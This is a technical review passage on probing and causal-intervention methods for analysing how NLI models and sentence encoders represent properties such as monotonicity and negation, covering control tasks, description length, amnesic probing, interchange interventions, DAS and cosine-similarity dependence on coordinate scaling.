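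The problem persists in small models trained in the usual way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scores 84.6% on MNLI but 52.4% on HANS, and 9.5% on the overlap pairs where the hypothesis doesn't follow. Kumon and Yanaka measured 52.3% on HANS for Gemma 3 1B, a small recent chat model. Neither result shows how the largest current models would do.

Most of these networks process the two sentences together, but a pair classifier on frozen vectors can detect overlap just as easily. With averaged word vectors, it has to rely on overlap, because it can't distinguish a hypothesis that swaps the premise's subject and object from one that repeats the premise.

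### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, changed the labels rather than removing something from the input. They wanted to know whether a probe's accuracy reflects the vectors or the probe's own capacity to learn. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on), using word vectors from ELMo, a pretrained network built from LSTMs.

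The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same every time the word occurs. "Cat", for example, might be tagged as a preposition everywhere it appears. These tags follow no pattern in English, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the control tags.

Suppose there are four equally common tags and 1,000 test words, of which 920 also occur in the training data. A large probe that memorises every control tag gets those 920 right, plus a quarter of the other 80 by guessing, for 94% accuracy. If it gets 96% of the real tags right, its selectivity is 96 − 94 = 2 points. A smaller probe gets 95% of the real tags right but only 60% of the control tags, so its selectivity is 35 points. The smaller probe's accuracy is better evidence about the vectors, because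 it is much worse at memorising individual words.

The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for a linear probe and for an MLP with one hidden layer.

| Vectors | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

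ELMo's second layer is hardly better than an untrained network when judged by accuracy, but clearly better when judged by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained vectors rely more on recognising individual words, which are harder to identify from the second layer. They also found that the MLP was far larger than necessary. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

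This explanation also shows a weakness of selectivity, which is that the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. If a vector makes it easy to identify the word, it makes any word-by-word labelling easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own method of extracting labels by prompting the model scored 74.5% on a control task. By selectivity, the method looked like the worst probe in the comparison, but other tests had suggested the opposite. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to penalising memorisation at all, since learning a language involves memorising its words.

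To work for sentences, the design also needs control labels that depend on something that recurs, such as the sentence's first noun, which Ramos Fernandez's experiment used. Most test sentences never occur in the training data, so if each sentence had its own random label, no probe could learn the labels, and every probe would look selective.

Ideally, a control tests for the shortcut the researcher suspects. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether inserting a vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in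 one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

### Description length

A probe that needs 100 examples to learn a property and one that needs 100,000 may end up with the same accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that reflects the difference. In their setup, Alice has a list of vectors with their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

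1. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels without any compression. With *K* possible labels, this takes *t*₁ log₂ *K* bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those *t*₁ examples, with the same settings, so they end up with identical probes.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending it costs −log₂ *p* bits.
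4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at examples *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*_S, the total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their vectors),

where *i* runs from 1 to *S* − 1 and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples. Voita and Titov call this the online code.

For example, take 1,000 examples with two equally common labels, and let the blocks end at 100, 500 and 1,000. With one encoder's vectors, the probe needs only 100 examples to give every correct label a probability of 0.9, which takes 0.152 bits per label. The total is 100 + 900 × 0.152 = 237 bits. With another encoder's vectors, the probe still gives each label a probability of 0.5, or 1 bit per label, after 100 examples and reaches 0.9 only after 500. The total is 100 + 400 + 500 × 0.152 = 576 bits. Both probes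 end up equally good, so the labels can be read from either set of vectors. Unlike accuracy, the code length also shows that they are easier to read from the first encoder's, because every label that the probe predicts badly while it is learning adds to the total.

Accuracy was misleading in one of Voita and Titov's experiments. With ELMo's word vectors from before any context is added, the probe scored higher on random control tags (96.3%) than on real part-of-speech tags (93.7%), even though the code for the real tags was much shorter (173,000 bits against 302,000). Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. A probe got 97.8% of part-of-speech tags right with trained vectors and 95.7% with untrained ones, while the code was 53% longer with the untrained vectors.

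Voita and Titov also tried a code that sends the probe's weights explicitly, and it gave similar results. Code length was more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could change which of ELMo's two layers had the higher accuracy, but it did not change which had the shorter code.

However, shortcuts can also reduce code length. A probe needs few examples to learn that "nobody" signals contradiction, so such a cue shortens the code. Code length measures how easily a probe can predict the labels, whether or not it relies on a shortcut.

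### The argument from information

People often describe probing as measuring how much information a vector contains about a property. Pimentel and colleagues showed that this description, taken literally, leads to an odd result. Let *S* be a sentence, *R* the vector or vectors an encoder computes from it, and *Y* the label.

1. The information that *R* gives about *Y* is I(*Y*; *R*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *R*), the uncertainty about the label before one knows *R* minus the uncertainty afterwards.
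2. The encoder computes *R* from *S* alone. Processing can lose information but can't create it, so I(*Y*; *R*) ≤ I(*Y*; *S*).
3. If no two sentences have the same *R*, then *R* determines *S*, and one could in principle recover the sentence from it. By the same rule, I(*Y*; *S*) ≤ I(*Y*; *R*).
4. The two quantities are therefore equal. *R* contains exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, whatever the label is and whether or not anyone has trained the encoder.
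5. A probe's average loss is, on average, at least H(*Y* | *R*), so a probe can only underestimate the information. The best estimate comes from the best probe, however complex. A perfect probe would measure I(*Y*; *S*), which is a fact about the language and not about the encoder.

The argument also works for inference, with a pair of sentences as *S* and the pair of vectors as *R*.

The argument's main assumption, in step 3, is that different sentences get different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues made this assumption about BERT's word vectors, and argued that even randomly chosen vectors would almost never coincide, since there are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences. This ignores the limited precision of computers, but that precision is usually enough to tell sentences apart. An InferSent vector has 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 bits if each takes 32 bits, while picking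 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only about 312 bits. The assumption does fail for averaged word vectors, because averaging loses word order and gives the same vector to sentences that contain the same words in a different order.

On this view, a strong result from an untrained encoder is unsurprising, because its vectors can contain as much information as a trained encoder's. Pimentel and colleagues also reject Hewitt and Liang's question of whether a probe has found structure in the vectors or just learned the task, calling it a false dichotomy.

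Pimentel and colleagues used large probes to compare BERT with fastText word vectors, which ignore context, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's. But for part-of-speech tags, the probes' estimates were higher for BERT in only five languages. In the others, the estimated gain from using BERT was negative, although the true gain cannot be. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data.

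The usual reply is that probing should measure how easily a limited system can extract the information. An encrypted letter contains all the information in the original, but it is less informative to a reader without the key. Systems that use sentence vectors are limited too. A search engine compares vectors with a simple formula, and a classifier has a fixed size and a finite training set. Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that research should turn to ease of extraction, but they add that it is hard to define and that counting a probe's layers is not enough. Voita and Titov's code length is one way to measure it.

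The reply justifies probing but changes what a score means. A score reflects how easily a probe can extract information, and this depends on the vectors, the kind of probe and the amount of training data together, so a sentence vector has no single degree of readability that holds for every kind of probe.

### When a probe fails

A low score has several possible explanations. A researcher can sometimes prove that the information is missing by finding two inputs that have the same vectors but different labels, because no probe could get both right.

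More often, the probe may be too weak. Hewitt and Liang also had probes predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. Even after they tuned every probe for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers scored 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for a bilinear probe, which can only multiply and add the numbers in two words' vectors. They conclude that the simpler probe can't access some of the information about sentence structure. A linear classifier on [*u*; *v*] is an extreme case, since it can't even detect whether two sentences are on the same topic.

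The probe may also have too little training data. In the table of hypothesis-only results, the four datasets on which the classifier gained nothing are the four smallest. One of them is SICK, where negation words are known to be informative. The hypotheses in these datasets may well contain cues that the network had too few examples to learn. If a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples is still rising at the end, the probe needs more data.

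Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, sums up the common view that a negative result is weak evidence that a property is absent. The result shows only that the kind of probe used could not find the property at the place where the researcher took the vectors.

### A probe that learned something else

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents different kinds of reasoning differently. They used 250 questions from each of three datasets to represent three kinds of reasoning: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for induction, and αNLI, which asks for the best explanation of two observations, for abduction. They recorded the model's vector at the last word of each input and trained a linear probe to predict the kind of reasoning from it. At layer 32 of 40, the probe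 was 100% accurate on questions it had not been trained on.

Each kind of reasoning came from a single dataset, though, so the probe could also succeed by recognising the dataset. LogiQA and ARC questions have four possible answers, while αNLI questions have two. A probe that used only this difference could identify every αNLI question and guess between the other two datasets, which would give 67% accuracy. Accuracy stayed near perfect when Sahoo and colleagues left out αNLI, so the number of answers can't be the only cue. But the probe could still tell the remaining datasets apart by their topic, vocabulary and style.

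Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to predict each vector from the dataset, the number of answers and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction from the vector. A probe trained on what remained scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

This test cannot show that. Each dataset contains only one kind of reasoning, so removing everything a regression can predict from an example's dataset also removes the average difference between the kinds of reasoning. A linear probe would then fall to about chance even if the model did represent them separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove genuine signal, and suggest leaving the dataset out of the regression in future work. Their design does show that the original 100% is no evidence for separate representations of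 reasoning, because a probe could reach it just by recognising the dataset.

Their other tests give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the closest description was the intended one 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They also tested whether the model uses the difference the probe had found, by pushing the model's vectors from one kind of reasoning towards another on questions the model had got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, while pushing in random directions corrected 31.7% on average. The gap was not significant (*p* = 0.286), but the test used at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

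Braun faced the same problem when trying to detect whether a model had trained on a benchmark's questions. A probe trained to separate two sets of texts will use any difference between them. Braun therefore requires sets that nobody could tell apart better than chance from the text alone if the model had trained on neither. Few benchmarks have such a matching set. For monotonicity, NLI-XY partly meets this requirement by putting the same kinds of word pairs into upward and downward contexts, but the wording of the contexts still differs.

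## Whether a model uses what a probe finds

A network can carry information that it never uses, so a probe can pass every control and still reveal nothing about how the network reaches its answers. BART seemed to carry unused information before it was trained on HELP, when its vectors already contained much of the monotonicity information but its answers hardly reflected it. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to change the input or something inside the network and check whether the answer changes as it should.

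### Properties that cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on inference data in which a chosen property was useless for the task. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 MNLI training pairs whose main verbs are both in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it can't help a network tell entailment from contradiction. They made similar sets in which every subject, or every object, is singular. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on random MNLI samples of the same size, in which the property does vary.

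They then froze the encoders and trained an MLP to predict the property from single sentence vectors. The words that carry the property differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising those words. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 50.

| Encoder | Tense: varied | Tense: constant | Subject: varied | Subject: constant | Object: varied | Object: constant |
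|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| LSTM, average | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, last vector | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Making the property useless lowered the score by 2.6 points at most. (A parser sorted the sentences, and its tense labels agreed with the standard ones only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped in.)

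Much of the information came from the encoders' initial GloVe vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead and trained on all of MNLI, the averaging LSTM's tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But even with random vectors, whether tense had varied in training made little difference to the score.

They also built an artificial task in which the premise entails the hypothesis if both strings start with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at a random position in a random half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the label. A probe could still tell from an LSTM's vector whether a string contained *c*, with accuracy well above chance. The probe did worse on a smaller LSTM, although that LSTM did the entailment task equally well. Networks may therefore keep information they don't need partly because they have spare capacity.

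High probe accuracy shows that a property can be extracted from a network's vectors, but it is no evidence that the network relies on that property. For a sentence encoder, what can be extracted is often what matters, because a frozen encoder only produces vectors for other models to use. A new classifier trained on those vectors can use tense whether or not the encoder's original task required it.

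### Changing the text

The simplest way to test whether a model uses what a probe finds is to edit the input. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) made four kinds of edit in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, using NLI-XY, which labels both the monotonicity of each context and the relation between the inserted words. In the examples below, the premise contains the word before the slash and the hypothesis contains the word after it.

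| Edit | Before | After | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, different monotonicity | You can't live without fruit / strawberries. | All fruit / strawberries study English. | Yes |
| Context, same monotonicity | He has no interest in seafood / oysters. | I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood / oysters. | No |
| Words, different relation | There's a cat on the pc / machine. | There's a cat on the tree / fruit tree. | Yes |
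| Words, same relation | There are no students / first-year students yet. | There are no people / women yet. | No |

For each kind of edit, the estimated effect is the fraction of examples in which the network's answer changes. Ideally it is 1 for relevant edits and 0 for irrelevant ones. These are the results for edits to the words:

| Network and its training | Irrelevant edits | Relevant edits |
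|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 0.341 | 0.350 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 0.332 | 0.361 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.343 | 0.613 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP | 0.276 | 0.754 |
| BART, MNLI | 0.342 | 0.618 |
| BART, MNLI and HELP | 0.268 | 0.766 |

BERT changed its answer about as often when the relation between the words stayed the same as when the relation changed. RoBERTa and BART did much better, especially after training on HELP. Surprisingly, this training made RoBERTa's answers depend more on the relation while lowering the accuracy of its word-relation probe.

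But better handling of contexts could explain part of the rise. Suppose the context is downward monotone and an edit replaces "fruit / raspberries" with two unrelated words. The correct answer changes from entailment to non-entailment, but a network that treats every context as upward answers non-entailment both times. Once it learns to recognise downward contexts, its answer changes with the edit, even if it represents word relations no better than before. Better handling of contexts can't explain why irrelevant edits also changed fewer answers.

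When the context was edited, RoBERTa trained on MNLI changed its answer about as often when it shouldn't have as when it should have. This is what one would expect if it treats every context as upward. Training on three more inference datasets didn't improve this, but training on HELP did, so the problem was the kind of training data and not the amount. Training on HELP also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI from 94% to 67%, measured with contradiction and neutral merged into one label.

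Editing the text shows which changes the answers respond to, but not how the network processes them.

### Removing a property from the vectors

Ravichander and colleagues suggested that if a network stays accurate after someone suppresses a property, it doesn't need that property. Elazar and colleagues had proposed a way to test this in 2020, under the name amnesic probing. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, applied it to the vector from which a network's final classifier predicts the inference label:

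1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from these vectors.
2. Remove the direction the probe uses. If *w* is a unit vector in that direction, replace each vector *x* with *x* − (*w*·*x*)*w*.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and repeat until probes do no better than guessing.
4. Give the altered vectors to the network's own classifier and count its correct answers.

The table shows what happened with RoBERTa trained on MNLI and HELP, which scored 79.8% on NLI-XY before any removal.

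| Property removed | Probe accuracy before (%) | Probe accuracy after (%) | Change in the network's accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation | 80.6 | 40.2 | +0.1 |
| Monotonicity | 87.7 | 41.4 | −0.1 |
| Both together | 64.5 | 20.5 | +0.3 |
| Entailment label | 78.1 | 40.6 | −1.6 |

The last row shows that the network's classifier still gets about 78% of the labels right from the altered vectors, so those vectors must still contain the label. The procedure only made the label undetectable to new probes. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the first three rows that RoBERTa uses neither of the two facts that determine the label.

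Rozanova and colleagues blame the large number of dimensions. RoBERTa's vectors have 1,024 numbers, but a probe for a property with two or three values finds only a few directions to remove in each round. If the network stores the same information in many directions, enough of it survives for the network to use. The usual control, removing equally many random directions, doesn't reveal the problem, because removing a few random directions has no effect either.

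They therefore tried the reverse, keeping only the directions that the probes had found. Accuracy rose quickly as they added back directions for the word relation, for both properties together or for the label. With directions for monotonicity, it rose hardly faster than with random ones. This is better evidence that the network uses the word relation, but the comparison is noisy, since as few as three random directions sometimes restored the network's full accuracy. The probes' directions may also encode other properties correlated with the intended one.

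### MoNLI and the swapping of vectors

Researchers can also replace information with information from another input, instead of deleting it, and predict what the network should answer. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced this method for inference models, along with the MoNLI dataset.

MoNLI consists of sentence pairs made by replacing one noun in a sentence from SNLI's training data with a more general or more specific noun that also occurs in SNLI. Each replacement gives two examples, one in each direction. For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", and the reverse pair is neutral. Of the 2,678 examples, 1,202 have the replaced noun in the scope of "not" and 1,476 have no negation.

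After training on SNLI, BERT scored 94.4% on the examples without negation and 2.2% on the examples with negation. Guessing would give 50%, so BERT was reliably treating negated sentences as if "not" were absent. Only 38 SNLI examples have negation in both sentences. MNLI has about 18,000 such examples, but adding MNLI to the training data barely changed the results.

Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT further on negated MoNLI examples and tested it on others with different nouns. It scored 90.0%, while its SNLI accuracy stayed almost the same at 90.5%. Because all the new training and test examples contain "not", a network could do well on the test by always reversing its answers about word pairs. A model that adds up word vectors scored 95.5%, but its SNLI accuracy fell from 78.9% to 65.9%. BERT's stable SNLI accuracy is therefore better evidence than its test score that it had learned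 when to reverse. The test set is also narrow, since 152 of its 200 examples involve "dog" or "building".

Correct answers don't show how a model reached them, so Geiger and colleagues compared BERT with a simple algorithm. The algorithm finds the relation between the two nouns and stores it in a variable, *lexrel*. It then returns that relation, reversed if the sentences contain "not".

They looked for *lexrel* in 36 places: the vectors of the start marker and the two nouns in each of BERT's 12 layers. Linear probes predicted *lexrel* with high accuracy and selectivity in 34 of them, and the final answer in 32. The results are compatible with BERT following the algorithm, but they hardly narrow down where BERT might use the information, because it is present almost everywhere they looked.

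An interchange intervention tests one place at a time:

1. Run the network on a base pair, such as the one about plants and flowers. The noun relation is reverse entailment, "not" reverses it, and the answer is entailment.
2. Run it on a source pair with the opposite noun relation, such as "A pug is asleep" and "A dog is asleep". Save the vector at the chosen place.
3. Run the base pair again, but overwrite the vector at that place with the saved one.
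4. Work out what the algorithm would answer if *lexrel* took its value from the source. It would now be forward entailment, and "not" would reverse it, so the answer should be neutral.
5. Compare this prediction with the network's new answer.

If the base and source have the same noun relation, the answer should not change. A network that stores *lexrel* in the chosen place and uses it from there should pass both kinds of test.

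Geiger and colleagues tested a random sample of swaps and chose the most promising location, the noun in the hypothesis at layer 3. They then ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of MoNLI examples, and searched for sets of examples in which every swap had the predicted effect. The largest sets they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If each swap had a random effect, the expected number of sets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. This comparison makes the result look stronger than it is, because it assumes the swaps are independent, and swaps between similar sentences are not. The set of 98 covers only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI.

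This is why Geiger and colleagues say "partially". The four sets don't overlap, and together they contain only 245 examples, or 9% of the dataset. The true share could be larger, since they tested only one place fully and their search wasn't guaranteed to find the largest sets. BERT might also store *lexrel* in different places for different sentences, or in only part of a vector.

### Variables spread across a vector

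Swapping a whole vector replaces everything in it. Swapping single coordinates would be more precise, but a network need not keep a variable in a coordinate of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*", where each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two internal numbers,

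*h*₁ = *p* cos 20° − *q* sin 20° and *h*₂ = *p* sin 20° + *q* cos 20°,

and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Take *p* = 0 and *q* = 1 as the base and *p* = *q* = 1 as the source. Giving the base the source's value of *p* should make the answer true. But copying *h*₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is still false, because *h*₁ mixes *p* with *q*. If one first rotates the two numbers by 20° to undo the mixing, they become *p* and *q* themselves. Copying the first of these and rotating back gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which is true.

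Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to swap. It changes the base vector *h*_b into

*h̃* = *h*_b + *BB*ᵀ(*h*_s − *h*_b),

where *h*_s is the source vector and the columns of *B* are *k* perpendicular unit vectors. The new vector has the source's values along those *k* directions, which span a subspace, and the base's values everywhere else. Training adjusts only *B*, to make the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions. The resulting score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on which network and algorithm agree. In the original method the researcher chooses *k*, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means that all interventions have the same effect in both.

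Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a language model trained to solve MoNLI and found a subspace for *lexrel* with a score of 100%. Closer inspection showed that the subspace consisted of two parts, each representing the identity of one noun. Swapping the subspace put a new pair of nouns into the network, which could then compute their relation later and give the same answers as if the relation itself had been stored there. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't prove that the subspace contains the variable it was trained to match.

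Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a different way to be misled. Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for some inputs and −1 for others, but no later part of the network reads it. The second is always 0, although later layers would react if it changed. Now swap along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2, from a source of (1, 0) into a base of (−1, 0). The two vectors' components along *v* differ by √2, so the result is

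(−1, 0) + √2 *v* = (0, 1).

The swap sets the second number to 1, which never happens in normal operation. This activates a dormant pathway and changes the answer. DAS searches for directions that change the answer as predicted, so it can find *v* even though the network normally uses neither number to tell the inputs apart.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, in a layer that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant to the task. They expect the illusion mostly inside a transformer's feed-forward layers, where many directions don't affect the layer's output, and think it less likely in the main vector that passes from layer to layer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) covers a related problem, in which interventions produce internal vectors unlike those in ordinary runs.

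### Negation in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, designed their experiments with these objections in mind. They studied two open-weight chat models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, without training them on the task. Each prompt has one or three assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", followed by a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model has to decide whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined.

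They propose that the models compare the sentences in two respects. Let *p*ᵢ be the polarity of assumption *i*, which is +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated, and let *p*_c be the polarity of the claim. Then:

- event matching, *m*ᵢ, is 1 if the assumption and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise;
- relative polarity, *ρ*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*p*_c, is +1 if the polarities agree and −1 if they differ;
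- the answer depends on Σ *m*ᵢ*ρ*ᵢ, with +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for unknown.

At most one assumption may match the claim. In the example, the events match and the polarities differ, so the sum is −1 and the answer is false.

Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini mostly answered correctly, with accuracies of 98.9% and 89.4% when given three assumptions. Adding or removing a negation in the matching assumption shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant one. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, could not do the task, as it almost never answered "unknown" even when no assumption matched.

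Doan and colleagues then used DAS to learn a 64-dimensional subspace for each variable. To test what a subspace contains, they chose swaps that would give different answers under rival explanations. For instance, if the base is the example above, reversing both polarities gives the source "John visited PlaceA" with the claim "John did not visit PlaceA". Both answers are false. If the swap transfers only the claim's polarity, the base then has two negated sentences and its answer should become true. The answer would stay false if the subspace instead held the source's answer or its relative polarity. In another control, the source differs from the base only in the assumption's polarity, so transferring the claim's polarity should change nothing.

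For relative polarity, reversing the polarity of either sentence alone in the source should flip the base's answer, and reversing both should preserve it. A subspace that holds only one sentence's polarity would fail this test. For event matching, the source's answer is sometimes the opposite of the one the swap should produce, so a swap that only copied the source's answer would fail.

The table gives interchange intervention accuracy, in per cent, on whichever control scored lowest. One set of swaps was at the last word of the claim and the other was just before the answer, each at the layer Doan and colleagues selected.

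| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim's polarity | 77.0 | 52.4 | 88.1 | 13.3 |
| Assumption's polarity | 68.3 | 41.7 | 70.2 | 15.3 |
| Relative polarity | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Event matching | 88.4 | 68.9 | 90.7 | 62.9 |

At the end of the claim, swaps can change each sentence's polarity separately with fair success. By the time the model answers, these separate swaps mostly fail, but swaps of relative polarity still work almost perfectly. This fits a process in which the models compare the two polarities and carry the result forward. The relative-polarity subspace was learned only from "did not", but it also worked with "never" and even with "failed to", which contains no negation word.

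To test whether matching and relative polarity work together, Doan and colleagues started from prompts with no matching assumption, where the answer is unknown. They transferred a match from one source and a relative polarity from another. The models then gave the predicted answer in 63% to 98% of cases, compared with at most 12.5% when the researchers transferred only one of the two.

The relative-polarity subspace failed a further test. When the base had a matching assumption and the source didn't, but both had the same relative polarity, transferring it should have preserved the answer. It did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. The learned subspace may be at fault. For bases with a match, its training included unmatched sources only when their relative polarity was the opposite of the base's, so a subspace that flips the answer for any unmatched source would have fitted the training data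 just as well. Alternatively, the models may not compute relative polarity when no event matches, since they don't need it. The failure also makes the joint result harder to interpret, because that test took relative polarity from sources without a match.

### What the controls leave open

The controls deal well with the alternative explanations they were designed for, including each sentence's polarity and the source's answer in the matching test. They can't separate relative polarity from the judgement that the claim is true. When the events match, the polarities agree if and only if the claim is true, so no swap between matching examples can distinguish them, as Doan and colleagues acknowledge. At the end of the claim, the models can't yet have stored a choice between the answer letters, because they haven't read the options.

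This ambiguity affects the transfer to natural text, which works best just before the answer, where the subspace is most likely to hold the decision itself. Doan and colleagues tested the subspaces, without further training, on 155 sets of four MNLI pairs in which negating either sentence switches the answer between true and false. Transferring the opposite relative polarity just before the answer reversed the preference between true and false in 85% of cases for Phi-4 Mini and 91% for Qwen3-8B. Transferring it at the end of the claim did so in only 62% and 41%.

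Event matching transferred less evenly. Swaps just before the answer changed a true or false answer to unknown in 89% of cases for Phi-4 Mini and 78% for Qwen3-8B, but the opposite change succeeded in only about 65%. Relative-polarity swaps with the same sources made these changes in at most 14% of cases, so the two subspaces have distinct effects on MNLI. In the artificial sentences, a match means identical subject, verb and object, a much simpler notion than natural text requires. The hypothesis also fails on quantifiers. "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but the subjects differ, so the hypothesis predicts "unknown".

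The controls don't settle the objection about dormant pathways. When Doan and colleagues replaced the values in each learned subspace with values from random examples, accuracy fell by 35 to 64 points more than when they did the same to a random subspace. But an illusory direction would also pass this test. In the two-number example, replacing the value along *v* is what activates the dormant pathway. A better defence is that Doan and colleagues swapped parts of the models' hidden states, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely, though not impossible.

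Most of these vectors depend on both the assumption and the claim, so they are not sentence vectors. The closest to one is the vector at the last word of an assumption, before the model has processed the claim. Doan and colleagues found a subspace for the assumption's polarity there too, about four layers earlier than at the end of the claim. Polarity is a property of one sentence, and swapping it can change the answer to a later claim. This vector can't encode relative polarity, because there is no claim yet to compare the assumption with.

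## How the reading of a vector depends on the task

Intervening on a vector inside a network shows how the rest of the network uses it. But a sentence encoder's vector is its final output, so whoever receives it has to choose how to read it. Search engines usually compare vectors with a fixed formula, cosine similarity, while a probe learns its own weights. These two methods can suggest opposite conclusions about the same vectors.

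### Stretching a coordinate

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The sentence vectors *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (1, 1) have a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.71. Multiplying the second coordinate of every vector by ten changes *v* to (1, 10) and lowers the cosine to 1/√101, or 0.10. Dividing by ten instead raises it to 0.995. The stretched vectors contain the same information as the originals, because the stretch can be undone, but their cosine now makes two fairly similar sentences look almost unrelated.

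A linear probe can still make all the same predictions after the stretch if its weights are adjusted. With weights (2, 3), it gave *v* a score of 2 + 3 = 5. With weights (2, 0.3), it gives the stretched vector the same score, 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. More generally, suppose we replace every vector *x* with *Dx*, where *D* is any invertible matrix. A probe with weights *w* can switch to (*D*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*, and its score for *Dx* is then exactly *w*·*x*. The cosine of *u* and *v*, however, becomes *u*ᵀ*D*ᵀ*Dv* divided by the lengths of *Du* and *Dv*, so it depends on *D*.

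Stretching each coordinate separately only rescales a pair classifier's features |*u* − *v*| and *u* ∘ *v*, so the classifier's weights can compensate. A rotation leaves every cosine unchanged, but it mixes the coordinates and so changes what a linear classifier can compute from those features.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) proves the general result and demonstrates it on two small image classifiers. Cain transformed the vectors in a late layer and adjusted the next layer's weights to compensate, so the predictions stayed identical. In the handwritten-digit classifier, the cosine between two images changed by 0.13 on average, and each image kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours.

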